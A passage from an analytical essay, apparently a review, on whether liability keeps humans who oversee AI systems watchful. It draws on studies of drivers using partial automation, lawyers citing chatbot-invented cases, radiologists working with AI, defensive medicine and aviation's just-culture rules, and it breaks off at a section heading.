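Employers might carry out oversight rules such as those in the EU AI Act by giving recruiters a notice that the decision is theirs. The notice would cost almost nothing, but if Kupfer and colleagues are right, it would do little to help applicants. However, their participants were mostly students with no job to lose, and 93 people in three groups are too few to rule out a small benefit.

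### Higher stakes and bonuses for independence

Liability raises the cost of being wrong. An economist would expect a person with more at stake to check more carefully, and Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, set out the reasoning in a simple model. A person can accept the AI's answer or work out her own, which takes effort. She gains a reward if the final answer is right and pays a penalty if it is wrong. She does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

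P(AI) ≥ P(human) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

where P(AI) is the AI's chance of being right and P(human) is hers if she makes the effort. Suppose that a right answer earns her 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and thinking costs her the equivalent of 1 penny. One divided by six is about 17 percentage points. If she would be right 80% of the time, she should still accept advice from an AI that is right only 64% of the time. She would be relying on it too much from the point of view of anyone who cares about the answer, but not through any bias or ignorance. Larger rewards or penalties shrink the gap, and this is the deterrence argument for liability in one line of algebra.

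*Raising the Stakes* (2025) compared people who made decisions with AI advice under low and raised stakes. Those with more at stake took longer to decide but were not significantly better at telling good advice from bad. When the AI was wrong, they also tended to abandon their own correct answers more often. This difference was not statistically significant and may be noise, but worried people may use the extra time to talk themselves out of the right answer.

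Holstein and colleagues tried a different remedy, a bonus for thinking independently. They recruited 180 people to identify distorted photographs with the help of an AI system and divided them equally among three pay schemes. In the ordinary scheme, every correct answer earned 6 pence. In the fixed-bonus scheme, it earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if the participant chose to solve the image herself. In the targeted scheme, the bonus was 6 pence but applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence.

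Both bonuses reduced reliance on the AI. Participants accepted its answer without trying the image themselves 51% of the time in the ordinary scheme, 13% with the fixed bonus and 20% with the targeted one. But accuracy barely changed, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3% respectively. The paper reports these differences as highly significant, but with 60 people in each group an ordinary test would not distinguish such small effects from chance, so the result seems to depend on how the researchers weighted their data. The targeted bonus looks more useful on the images where people were generally better than the AI, as accuracy on those rose from 50% to 57%.

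Many participants learned to collect the bonus without solving the image. They chose to solve it themselves, then submitted the answer the AI had already shown them. This happened 45% of the time with the fixed bonus, against 17% in the ordinary scheme. Some may have agreed with the AI, but several wrote that they did it for the money.

The same trick would fool an employer or a court that treats an independent review as proof of care. A doctor could open the scan, wait a minute and record the program's diagnosis as her own. Her log would look the same as the log of a colleague who had examined it.

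### Feeling responsible with only one option

Responsibility may also depend on what the overseer can do. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to monitor an autonomous delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever participants chose. Afterwards, they rated how responsible everyone was.

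Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible than the other groups, and felt they had known less and contributed less to what happened. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Participants with one action handled more emergencies successfully than the others, because the only action the system offered was the correct one. They could reject it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

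This supports the agency argument's premise that automation weakens people's sense of responsibility, at least when it leaves them no real choice. But people in that situation are right to feel less responsible. Punishing someone for approving the only action available would not restore her judgement, because the system never let her use it.

The results from the other groups may be more troubling, because participants who had a choice of actions felt more responsible for the final crash than those who did not, even though nobody could have prevented it. Some of that feeling may have come from earlier crashes that they had caused. But a second button, even a useless one, may be enough to make an overseer accept blame. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices, which they consider neither effective oversight nor a fair basis for responsibility.

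### An interview today and a lawsuit years later

None of these experiments made anyone legally liable for a mistake. The closest recent work, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), reports a randomised trial on how liability judgments depend on whether a doctor follows or rejects an AI system's advice. It concerns how other people judge the doctor and does not measure whether the prospect of being judged makes doctors more vigilant. There seems to be no published experiment that varies overseers' own liability and counts the machine errors they catch.

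In the meantime, people often use the flight experiments as a substitute. But a student who expects an interview knows that it is certain to happen within the hour and will cover what she is doing now. A doctor who approves a program's advice knows that most of her mistakes will never lead to a claim. If one does, it will probably settle out of court or take years to litigate, as Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes about malpractice cases generally. Few English doctors can know a colleague whom a patient has sued for trusting a program, because claims about AI are so new. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor.

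The model from Holstein and colleagues shows how much the chance of a claim matters. Suppose that a successful claim would cost a doctor the equivalent of $50,000 in time, worry and reputation, and that checking a case properly costs her $20 of effort. If every error led to a claim, she would accept the program's answer only if it was at most 0.04 percentage points less reliable than her own. If one error in 100 led to a claim, the expected penalty would fall to $500, and she would tolerate a program that was 4 points less reliable than she was. That is still a small gap, which suggests that a rare lawsuit could motivate a perfectly calculating doctor, but it is doubtful that it would motivate a real one at the end of a long shift. Research on crime supports this doubt. In a 2013 review, the American criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much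 more than the severity of the punishment.

The students in Skitka's first experiment also flew for a little over an hour in total, whereas a radiologist may work with the same program for ten years. As Wilkins points out, nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. They might fade as the program keeps being right, or grow if conversations with colleagues teach the doctor about the program's mistakes.

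Researchers could test whether the threat of a lawsuit affects overseers differently from the prospect of an interview. They could pay people to oversee an imperfect AI system for several months and give each of them $1,000 to keep at the end. One group would lose $10 for every error they missed, as soon as it happened. A second group would have a 1% chance of losing the full $1,000 for each missed error, and would find out only at the end. The expected penalty per missed error would be about the same in both groups. A third group would lose nothing but would have to explain a few randomly chosen decisions to a colleague every month, and a fourth would do the work with no penalties or reviews. If the second group caught no more errors than the fourth, it would be hard to defend lawsuits as a way to keep overseers alert, though they might still be a good way to compensate victims.

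## Whether personal responsibility keeps drivers and lawyers watchful

Drivers who use Level 2 systems and lawyers who use AI for legal research can already face a personal penalty if they fail to check the machine. Checking is easier for lawyers, who can look up each of a chatbot's citations before filing, than for drivers, who have to notice a rare danger within seconds, often after a long time with little to do. So if the threat of a penalty keeps any overseers watchful, it should work on lawyers.

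Drivers and lawyers do not provide a controlled test of whether responsibility keeps people watchful. Every driver using a Level 2 system on a public road is responsible for watching the road, so studies of these drivers can show how well responsible people supervise, but not how much worse they would do without that responsibility.

### Driving with the system on

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, describes two studies the institute ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, for four weeks, 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo whose Level 2 system required them to keep their hands on the wheel. On highways, they ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the system on than with it off.

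Volvo updated the system twice during the research, so the researchers analysed three groups of volunteers separately. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group changed little, but its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. Some of the difference may come from when drivers chose to switch it on. They might have saved it for empty, straight roads, where they would have been more willing to eat or do something else distracting even without it.

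In the other study, 14 people who had never used such a system drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked drivers' attention only by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it showed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip. Over about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

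Between the first and fourth weeks, the number of reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, but the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned when to nudge the wheel. They also looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often in the seconds around each reminder.

Recent laboratory work has produced similar results. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that drivers responded to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when the system was driving than when they drove themselves. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites evidence that drivers using hands-off systems look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at places where danger may appear.

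### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

An obvious remedy is to make drivers keep their eyes on the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether that would be enough. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers had to supervise a highly reliable system. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag.

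Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise did not prevent these crashes either. The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. They recommended that carmakers either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system only assists the driver. All the researchers worked at Volvo Cars, which had little to gain from this conclusion.

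The 28% figure may not carry over to public roads. Drivers on a test track may assume that the organisers would not let them get hurt, and a driver might reasonably decide to run over a garbage bag. But the result makes it hard to treat a crash as proof that the driver was not watching.

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people each make five 25-minute city drives in a simulator with a reliable hands-free system. Before every drive, an experimenter told them they were responsible for monitoring the system. Cameras tracked their eyes and triggered warnings if they looked away for too long. Near the end of the last drive, the car approached a construction barrier in its lane and did not react or give a warning.

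At 30 km/h, a driver had almost six seconds between passing a speed-limit sign and reaching the barrier, which is plenty of time to stop. Twelve people came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and three of them hit the barrier.

Before the silent failure, 22 of the drivers had used a system that never failed. The other 23 had met situations in every drive that the system could not handle, and it had warned them four seconds before each time it switched off. This second group reacted significantly faster to the silent failure. One of them hit the barrier, compared with two in the first group, but that difference is too small to mean anything. The researchers also tested the two groups months apart instead of assigning drivers to them at random.

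Participants in this experiment were told to monitor the car but also to make the journey as comfortable as possible, and they had a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach. Real drivers are in a rather similar position when a carmaker advertises a relaxing drive and puts the duty to supervise in the manual.

### Which failures a legal threat could reach

A driver may fail to keep watch because she does not know that she is responsible at that moment, and the threat of a penalty cannot motivate her then. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that drivers commonly misunderstand what their system can do and lose track of which mode the car is in. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a study of groups riding in a Tesla, describes a driver who thought that Autopilot was on until the experimenter told him to turn it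 back on. News of a conviction might correct the general belief that the car drives itself, but a driver who is wrong about whether the system is on needs a clearer display.

Other drivers know that they are responsible and stop paying attention anyway. Some do so by choice, for example by picking up a phone, and the law can influence that choice. In 2010 and 2011 NHTSA sponsored advertising and police crackdowns against hand-held phones in Hartford and Syracuse. Observers then saw phone use fall by 57% in Hartford and by about a third in Syracuse. Those drivers had ordinary cars, and they feared being stopped by the police, which is a much more immediate threat than a lawsuit after a crash.

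But attention can also drift involuntarily. As Beckers and colleagues note, drivers' minds tend to wander when the task is monotonous, and supervising a reliable system often is. At most, the law could discourage a driver from using the system on a long, dull journey, which would help only if she drove more safely without it.

Finally, a driver may watch the road but expect the car to act, as many of the drivers on Volvo's test track probably did. She believes she is already doing what the law asks, so a heavier penalty gives her no reason to change, though a very frightened driver might brake earlier just in case. In court, she could look more careless than someone who glanced away, because the camera would show her staring at a stationary car for several seconds and doing nothing. Her lawyer could cite the test-track result as evidence that people who know their duty commonly make this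 mistake, but a jury might also notice that most of the drivers did not make it.

Nobody knows what share of real crashes falls under each explanation. Criminal cases are a poor guide because prosecutors tend to charge drivers with obvious lapses, which are also the ones that the threat of punishment is most likely to deter.

### Cameras and lockouts

Carmakers can respond to inattention long before it causes a crash, and their response is faster and more certain than a lawsuit. Police in the United States record roughly one crash for every 500,000 miles driven, so a driver may go many years without any legal consequence for looking away. The Tesla drivers received a warning about every three miles and, on average, responded to a reminder within about three seconds.

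However, some drivers learned from the reminders how to satisfy the sensor. About half of the warnings went to people who had a hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough, so drivers had good reason to treat the warnings as a nuisance. Cameras that track the driver's eyes are harder to satisfy with a nudge of the wheel, and UN Regulation No. 171 now requires new types of Level 2 system to monitor where the driver looks.

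The cameras in the study by Nkusi and colleagues followed that regulation and the protocol of Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates car safety. They warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at once, or for ten seconds in total within any half-minute. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 69 metres in five seconds. Drivers could also look away for almost a third of the time without a warning, and the participants averaged about 20%. Nkusi and colleagues recommend adjusting the warnings to how the driver has been looking at the road, for example by counting glances of more than one second.

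A lockout adds a small but certain penalty. In the Tesla study, 16 warnings ended in a lockout, and 12 of those involved the same driver, so the penalty did not teach that driver to respond in time. Ten of the 14 drivers were never locked out, so the earlier alarms may have been enough for them. Unlike a fine, a lockout can protect other people even if it deters nobody, because the driver has to go back to driving the car herself.

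Safeguards vary between manufacturers. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, many systems did not adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road, and many gave reminders that were too late or too weak. How a system responds to steering may also matter. Some systems switch off whenever the driver steers, while others allow shared steering, in which the driver can steer a little and the system then carries on. In a survey of 1,260 owners, those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous (IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*). These are owners' predictions of their own behavior, and more cautious drivers may have chosen cars that allow shared steering.

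None of these studies counted real crashes or varied the driver's legal liability, so they cannot settle whether monitoring prevents more harm than liability does. They show that monitoring helps drivers whose attention drifts involuntarily, which liability can hardly do. Neither helps a driver who is watching the road but expects the car to brake. The most promising result for such drivers is that people who had regularly taken over from the system reacted faster when it failed without warning. Carmakers therefore have a reason to announce the system's limits often, even if customers find this irritating.

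### Lawyers who file invented cases

Chatbots can invent court decisions, complete with names, dates and quotations. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and believes that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her case. A federal appeals court held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on and confirm that they exist, a duty that also applies when they use AI.

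The best-known breach is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about invented material, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

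The $5,000 fine in *Mata* seems to have been the first American sanction against lawyers for citing cases made up by AI, though a court in Maine had sanctioned a self-represented litigant eight days earlier. One of the lawyers in *Mata* said he had not known that ChatGPT could make up cases. After the worldwide publicity, few lawyers could still say so, and the case may have done more good by making the profession aware of the problem than by deterring lawyers with the fine.

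Telling lawyers about the risk does not help when they already know it and still do not check. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which a defence lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. The court ordered him to explain, and his explanation contained another false citation. The judge warned him that using new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases, but he then filed another brief with an invented case.

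The lawyer told the court that he had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client, who was in no position to check the citations, lost the case. In October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs against him. Even a direct warning from a judge had not been enough to keep him watchful.

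The English High Court issued its main warning in June 2025, in two cases heard together as *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The judges said that lawyers who cite nonexistent cases risk contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. They also said that guidance alone was not enough and called on managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures.

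Invented cases have continued to reach English courts. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks them, had counted 76 confirmed or suspected British examples by September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026). Two months later, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have meant to use AI, much as a driver may be unsure which mode her car is in.

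The penalties are mostly modest. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed Charlotin's list in October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which only 116 recorded a professional sanction. In the 158 entries with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. If checking a brief takes a lawyer two hours, worth $600 in total to her, she would need to expect at least a 20% chance of a $3,000 penalty to check for financial reasons alone. She may care much more about her reputation, since a judge's opinion with her name in it stays online.

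Courts also tend to punish lawyers more for covering up a mistake than for making it. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a good reason to confess quickly but a weaker reason to check in the first place, because a lawyer who expects leniency after an apology has less to fear from skipping the check.

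### Why the counts cannot show whether sanctions work

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most of the American entries involve people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose. For American lawyers alone, Vaquill counted 4 entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. These figures may seem to show that *Mata* did not deter lawyers.

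That inference does not follow, because the number of cases depends on how many lawyers use AI, how often they file its fabrications without checking them, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Sanctions are meant to reduce only the second of these. The table gives hypothetical figures for two years.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings that lawyers prepared with AI | 1,000 | 20,000 |
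| Share containing an invented case | 10% | 2% |
| Share of those that a court notices | 10% | 50% |
| Decisions in the database | 10 | 200 |

The number of decisions rises twentyfold, even though lawyers become one-fifth as likely to file an invented case. The real figures for the first two rows are unknown, but lawyers' use of AI has clearly grown. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share using AI tools rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024.

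Detection has probably improved as well, because opposing lawyers and judges now know to look for fake cases. Lawyers who find them can embarrass the other side and recover their fees. A New York Times headline from November 2025, which Currier reproduces on a copyright blog, calls lawyers who expose such errors "vigilante lawyers".

New cases worldwide have fallen during 2026. Robert gives 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, also reports the falls in the second and third quarters. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, so it would be just as wrong to credit sanctions with it. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not peer reviewed, in which recent models almost never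 cited nonexistent sources.

Some of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. Robert's figures imply that about 944 of the cases date from before 2026, but the database held only 712 when Ochsner wrote *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* at the end of December 2025. If the two figures are comparable, the count for the earlier years has since grown by about a third, and the counts for the latest quarters could grow too.

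Researchers could estimate how often court filings cite nonexistent sources by checking a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, did a similar audit of scientific publishing, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimating that nearly 147,000 references from 2025 were to works that do not exist. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of the errors. There seems to be no similar audit of court filings. If there were, researchers could take lawyers using the same AI models in the same months and compare those in places where courts had just imposed heavy sanctions with those elsewhere.

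Courts could also check citations when lawyers file briefs. Software can easily check whether a case exists, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. A filing system that rejected briefs with unknown citations would work like a lockout, without depending on a lawyer's fear of a fine. It might wrongly reject some briefs that cite real but obscure cases, so a clerk would need to be able to override it.

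Such a system would not catch a real case that does not support the lawyer's argument. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, even though these tools retrieve real documents before they answer. Checking that 60 cases exist might take an hour, but reading each for 20 minutes would take 20 hours. The other side's lawyer has to do much of the same reading to notice the error, so a lawyer who skips the reading saves more time, and is less likely to face a penalty, than one who skips checking that the cases exist.

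## Whether liability makes overseers defensive

A lawyer who fears a sanction might read every case she cites, stop using AI, or add a paragraph to each brief certifying that she has checked it. All three protect her, but the added paragraph does not help her client.

Defensive decision-making means choosing the option that best protects the decision-maker from blame instead of the one that is best for the person affected. A loan reviewer may approve a rejection she thinks is wrong because her bank would find it hard to blame her for agreeing with its own software. If the software recently caused a scandal, she may override it to avoid blame. She may send every case to her manager, or spend less time reading files so that she can write notes showing she looked at them. If she discovers that she approved a mistake, she may keep quiet. She may also refuse the job, which leaves it to someone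 with less experience or less to lose.

### Following advice she thinks is wrong

Suppose an AI system recommends the standard dose of a drug, and the doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that this patient needs a different one. Wrongly following the AI and wrongly overriding it would harm the patient equally. If she follows the AI and it is wrong, she expects the blame to cost her $20,000 in time, worry and reputation. If she overrides it and it is right, she expects to lose $50,000, because the patient's lawyer can tell the jury that the AI had recommended the correct dose.

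| The doctor's choice | If the AI is right (40%) | If the AI is wrong (60%) | Patient's risk of harm | Doctor's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | No harm | Harm, and she loses $20,000 | 60% | $12,000 |
| Override the AI | Harm, and she loses $50,000 | No harm | 40% | $20,000 |

Following the AI is cheaper for the doctor, although overriding it is better for the patient. If she considered only her own costs, she would follow the AI unless she was more than 71% sure it was wrong.

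Most doctors also care about their patients, so this doctor will override the AI if avoiding the harm is worth more than $40,000 to her. If the law doubled both penalties, it would have to be worth more than $80,000. Heavier penalties therefore make the problem worse as long as one mistake costs her more than the other. If both cost her the same, her interests would match the patient's however heavy the penalties were.

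### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Evidence that the two mistakes expose a doctor to different degrees of liability comes mainly from experiments with mock jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability. The researchers excluded about a third of the 2,060 people who finished, mostly for failing comprehension questions, but the results were similar when everyone was included.

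Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new American participants and added German doctors and German members of the public. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judge, whereas American juries hear experts hired by each side.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
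|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | about 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

Every group gave its lowest average rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice from the AI. A cautious doctor would therefore accept a standard recommendation unless she was very confident that it was wrong. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, the Americans in 2020 slightly preferred the doctor who accepted it. In the later surveys, accepting or rejecting the non-standard advice made no meaningful difference to the ratings, so a cautious doctor could use her own judgement.

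The American penalty for rejecting standard advice also shrank, from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, though the two samples may have differed in other ways. Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as doctors used AI more, because people tend to think common behaviour is reasonable. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* raises a similar worry, that doctors may feel pressure to defer to AI against their own judgement once it becomes part of standard care. The American results do not yet support this.

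These experiments measure how people judge a doctor after her patient is harmed. A doctor who prevents the harm by rejecting bad advice has nothing to defend in court. So if she is nearly certain that the AI is wrong, rejecting its advice may be safer for both her and her patient.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

An AI system that reads scans creates a more lopsided risk, because a missed bleed can kill a patient, while a false alarm usually means another scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the other had missed a chest abnormality in a patient who died after the delay in treatment. Some participants read that an AI system had also looked at the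 scan.

In the brain-bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. The share fell to half when the AI had also missed the bleed and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. The psychologist Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says a radiologist may face an "AI penalty" for missing something that the AI detected. A cautious radiologist would therefore agree with the AI whenever it reported bleeding, but would have much less legal reason to trust it when it reported nothing.

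The radiologist's lawyer can reduce the penalty by telling the jury how often the AI makes mistakes. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third if they learned how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong. This could be fair to a radiologist who missed something difficult, but it could also help excuse a careless miss if the AI made the same one.

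*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. When she had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% thought she had failed in her duty to the patient. When she had read it both before and after seeing the result, and missed the bleed each time, 52.9% thought so.

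A cautious radiologist would therefore record an opinion before looking at the AI's result. This could make her a better reader, because she would have to examine the scan without knowing what the AI had found. But she could also type "no bleed" after a glance and get the same legal protection. The study doesn't show which she would do, because it measured jurors' behaviour, not radiologists'. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, it is also unknown whether reading twice would protect her if the AI missed the bleed too.

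### What radiologists do when the AI's answer is on file

Jury studies show what would protect a doctor, but the doctor may not know or care about it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) observed six radiologists directly in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They worked without AI the first time. In the other three sessions, they saw results that they thought came from different AI programs, but the researchers had written the results and made 12 of them wrong. For one of these sessions, the researchers said that the AI's results would not be saved, and for the other two they said that the results would stay on file.

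| Radiologists' errors on the X-rays that the AI got wrong | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, when the AI said "normal" | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Unnecessary follow-up scans, when the AI said "abnormal" | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

Most of the additional errors came from seeing a wrong AI answer at all, which is ordinary automation bias. Keeping the answer on file raised the rates of missed cancers and unnecessary scans by about six percentage points each. Only the increase in unnecessary scans was statistically significant, so the increase in missed cancers may be due to chance. If it is real, keeping the answer on file made the radiologists more deferential to the AI and not just more cautious, because caution would have led them to miss fewer cancers. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with an AI seems legally safer when its answer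 is on file.

This evidence is thin. The researchers analysed data from only five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who had partly guessed the study's purpose. All six worked with the researchers and became co-authors, and none of them risked a lawsuit.

A larger trial could also compare keeping the AI's answer on file with marking the suspicious area on the image. In the fourth session, the AI's results stayed on file and a box marked each area it had flagged. The radiologists then missed 20.7% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 33.0% without boxes. These X-rays had no boxes themselves, so the researchers suggest that boxes on the other X-rays made those easier to read and let the radiologists put more effort into searching the rest. That session always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

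Some doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* feared legal trouble if their own assessment of a psychiatric patient did not match the AI's. The interviews don't show how many doctors change their decisions because of this fear.

### Defensive medicine

Researchers have much more evidence about how doctors respond to malpractice law in general. In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties said they practised defensive medicine. Of those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% said they had ordered a scan the patient did not need. Of all the doctors surveyed, 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients who seemed likely to sue. These restrictions are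 the nearest thing to evidence that liability makes people refuse a role.

The survey took place while malpractice insurance was becoming much more expensive in Pennsylvania and doctors were campaigning for limits on lawsuits, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Even an honest doctor may not know whether she ordered a scan to protect herself or because she was worried about the patient.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, avoided this problem by measuring the care patients received. They used an unusual feature of American law. Active-duty soldiers could not sue over negligent treatment by military doctors at a military hospital, but their families and retired soldiers could. Anyone, including a soldier, could sue over treatment at a civilian hospital.

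Because soldiers tend to be younger and healthier than other patients, Frakes and Gruber compared soldiers treated on base, who could not sue, with soldiers treated off base, who could. They made the same comparison for patients who could sue in either place, to remove other differences between the hospitals. They also looked at what happened when the military closed base hospitals, which moved many soldiers into civilian ones. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from NBER, an American economics research organisation.

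Spending on hospital patients was about 5% lower when they could not sue, and diagnostic testing was 22% lower. The researchers found no evidence that patients who could not sue were more likely to die or return to hospital, so those measures do not show that the threat of a lawsuit made doctors more careful in a useful way.

A difference of only 5% can be consistent with a survey in which 93% of doctors said they practised defensively, if nearly every doctor orders an unnecessary test now and then. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, Frakes and Gruber call the effect on American health spending limited. The effect might be larger for doctors who can be sued personally, since patients who sue over care at a military hospital normally sue the government. It might also differ for doctors paid by the test, because military doctors are more likely to receive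 a salary.

For a radiologist working with AI, the equivalent of an extra test is a follow-up scan for every patient the AI flags. Penn State quotes Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, as saying that this causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises costs for everyone else. The military study suggests this response is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the follow-up after an AI flag is defensive.

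### Just culture in aviation

The most damaging forms of defensiveness may be the hardest to see, because someone who hides a mistake leaves no record of it. Aviation regulators worry about this because accidents are rare and investigators learn most from near misses, which they often know about only if a pilot or controller reports them. A controller who expects to be prosecuted has a reason not to report one.

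The aviation industry's answer is "just culture", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines as a culture that does not punish people for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. A controller who confuses two similar call signs on a busy shift should be protected from punishment if she reports it, but a controller who was drunk should not be.

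Under the regulation, employers may not penalise staff because of a report, and governments should not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned about only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or, in the wording that *European Union Regulations* reproduces, a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. National criminal law can also override the limit on proceedings. A controller therefore has to decide whether to report before she knows how a prosecutor would classify her conduct.

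### The controllers at Schiphol

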